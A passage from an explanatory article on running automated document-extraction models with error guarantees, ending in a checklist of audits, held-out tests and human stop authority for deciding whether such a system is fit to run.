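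Here that is 120 divided by the number of errors, so the difference falls to one percentage point after 12,000 errors, or 24 days at 500 a day. The guarantee holds for any documents, even under deliberate manipulation, but it assumes that the auditor is always right. A long-run average can also still include one very expensive mistake. In tests on safety screening, text annotation and image labelling, Gibbs and colleagues found error shares close to the targets, with a few slightly above.

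### A checklist for deciding whether a system is fit to run

If the answer to any of these questions is no, people should keep confirming the system's values before they take effect:

- Did the final test include suppliers, templates and dates that played no part in building the system or setting its threshold?
- Did the company fix the threshold before the test and report coverage beside selective risk?
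- Is the upper bound on the error rate, as well as the observed rate, within the limit for every critical field type?
- Has the company measured errors separately for the groups most likely to do badly, such as handwritten forms?
- Can the staff check every declined field without rushing, and does the company know how many errors they miss?
- Do people audit a random sample of accepted values every week, with an alarm level set in advance?
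- Would a daily rerun of fixed documents reveal a silent change to the model?
- Does a named person have the authority to stop automatic release and restore the last approved version?
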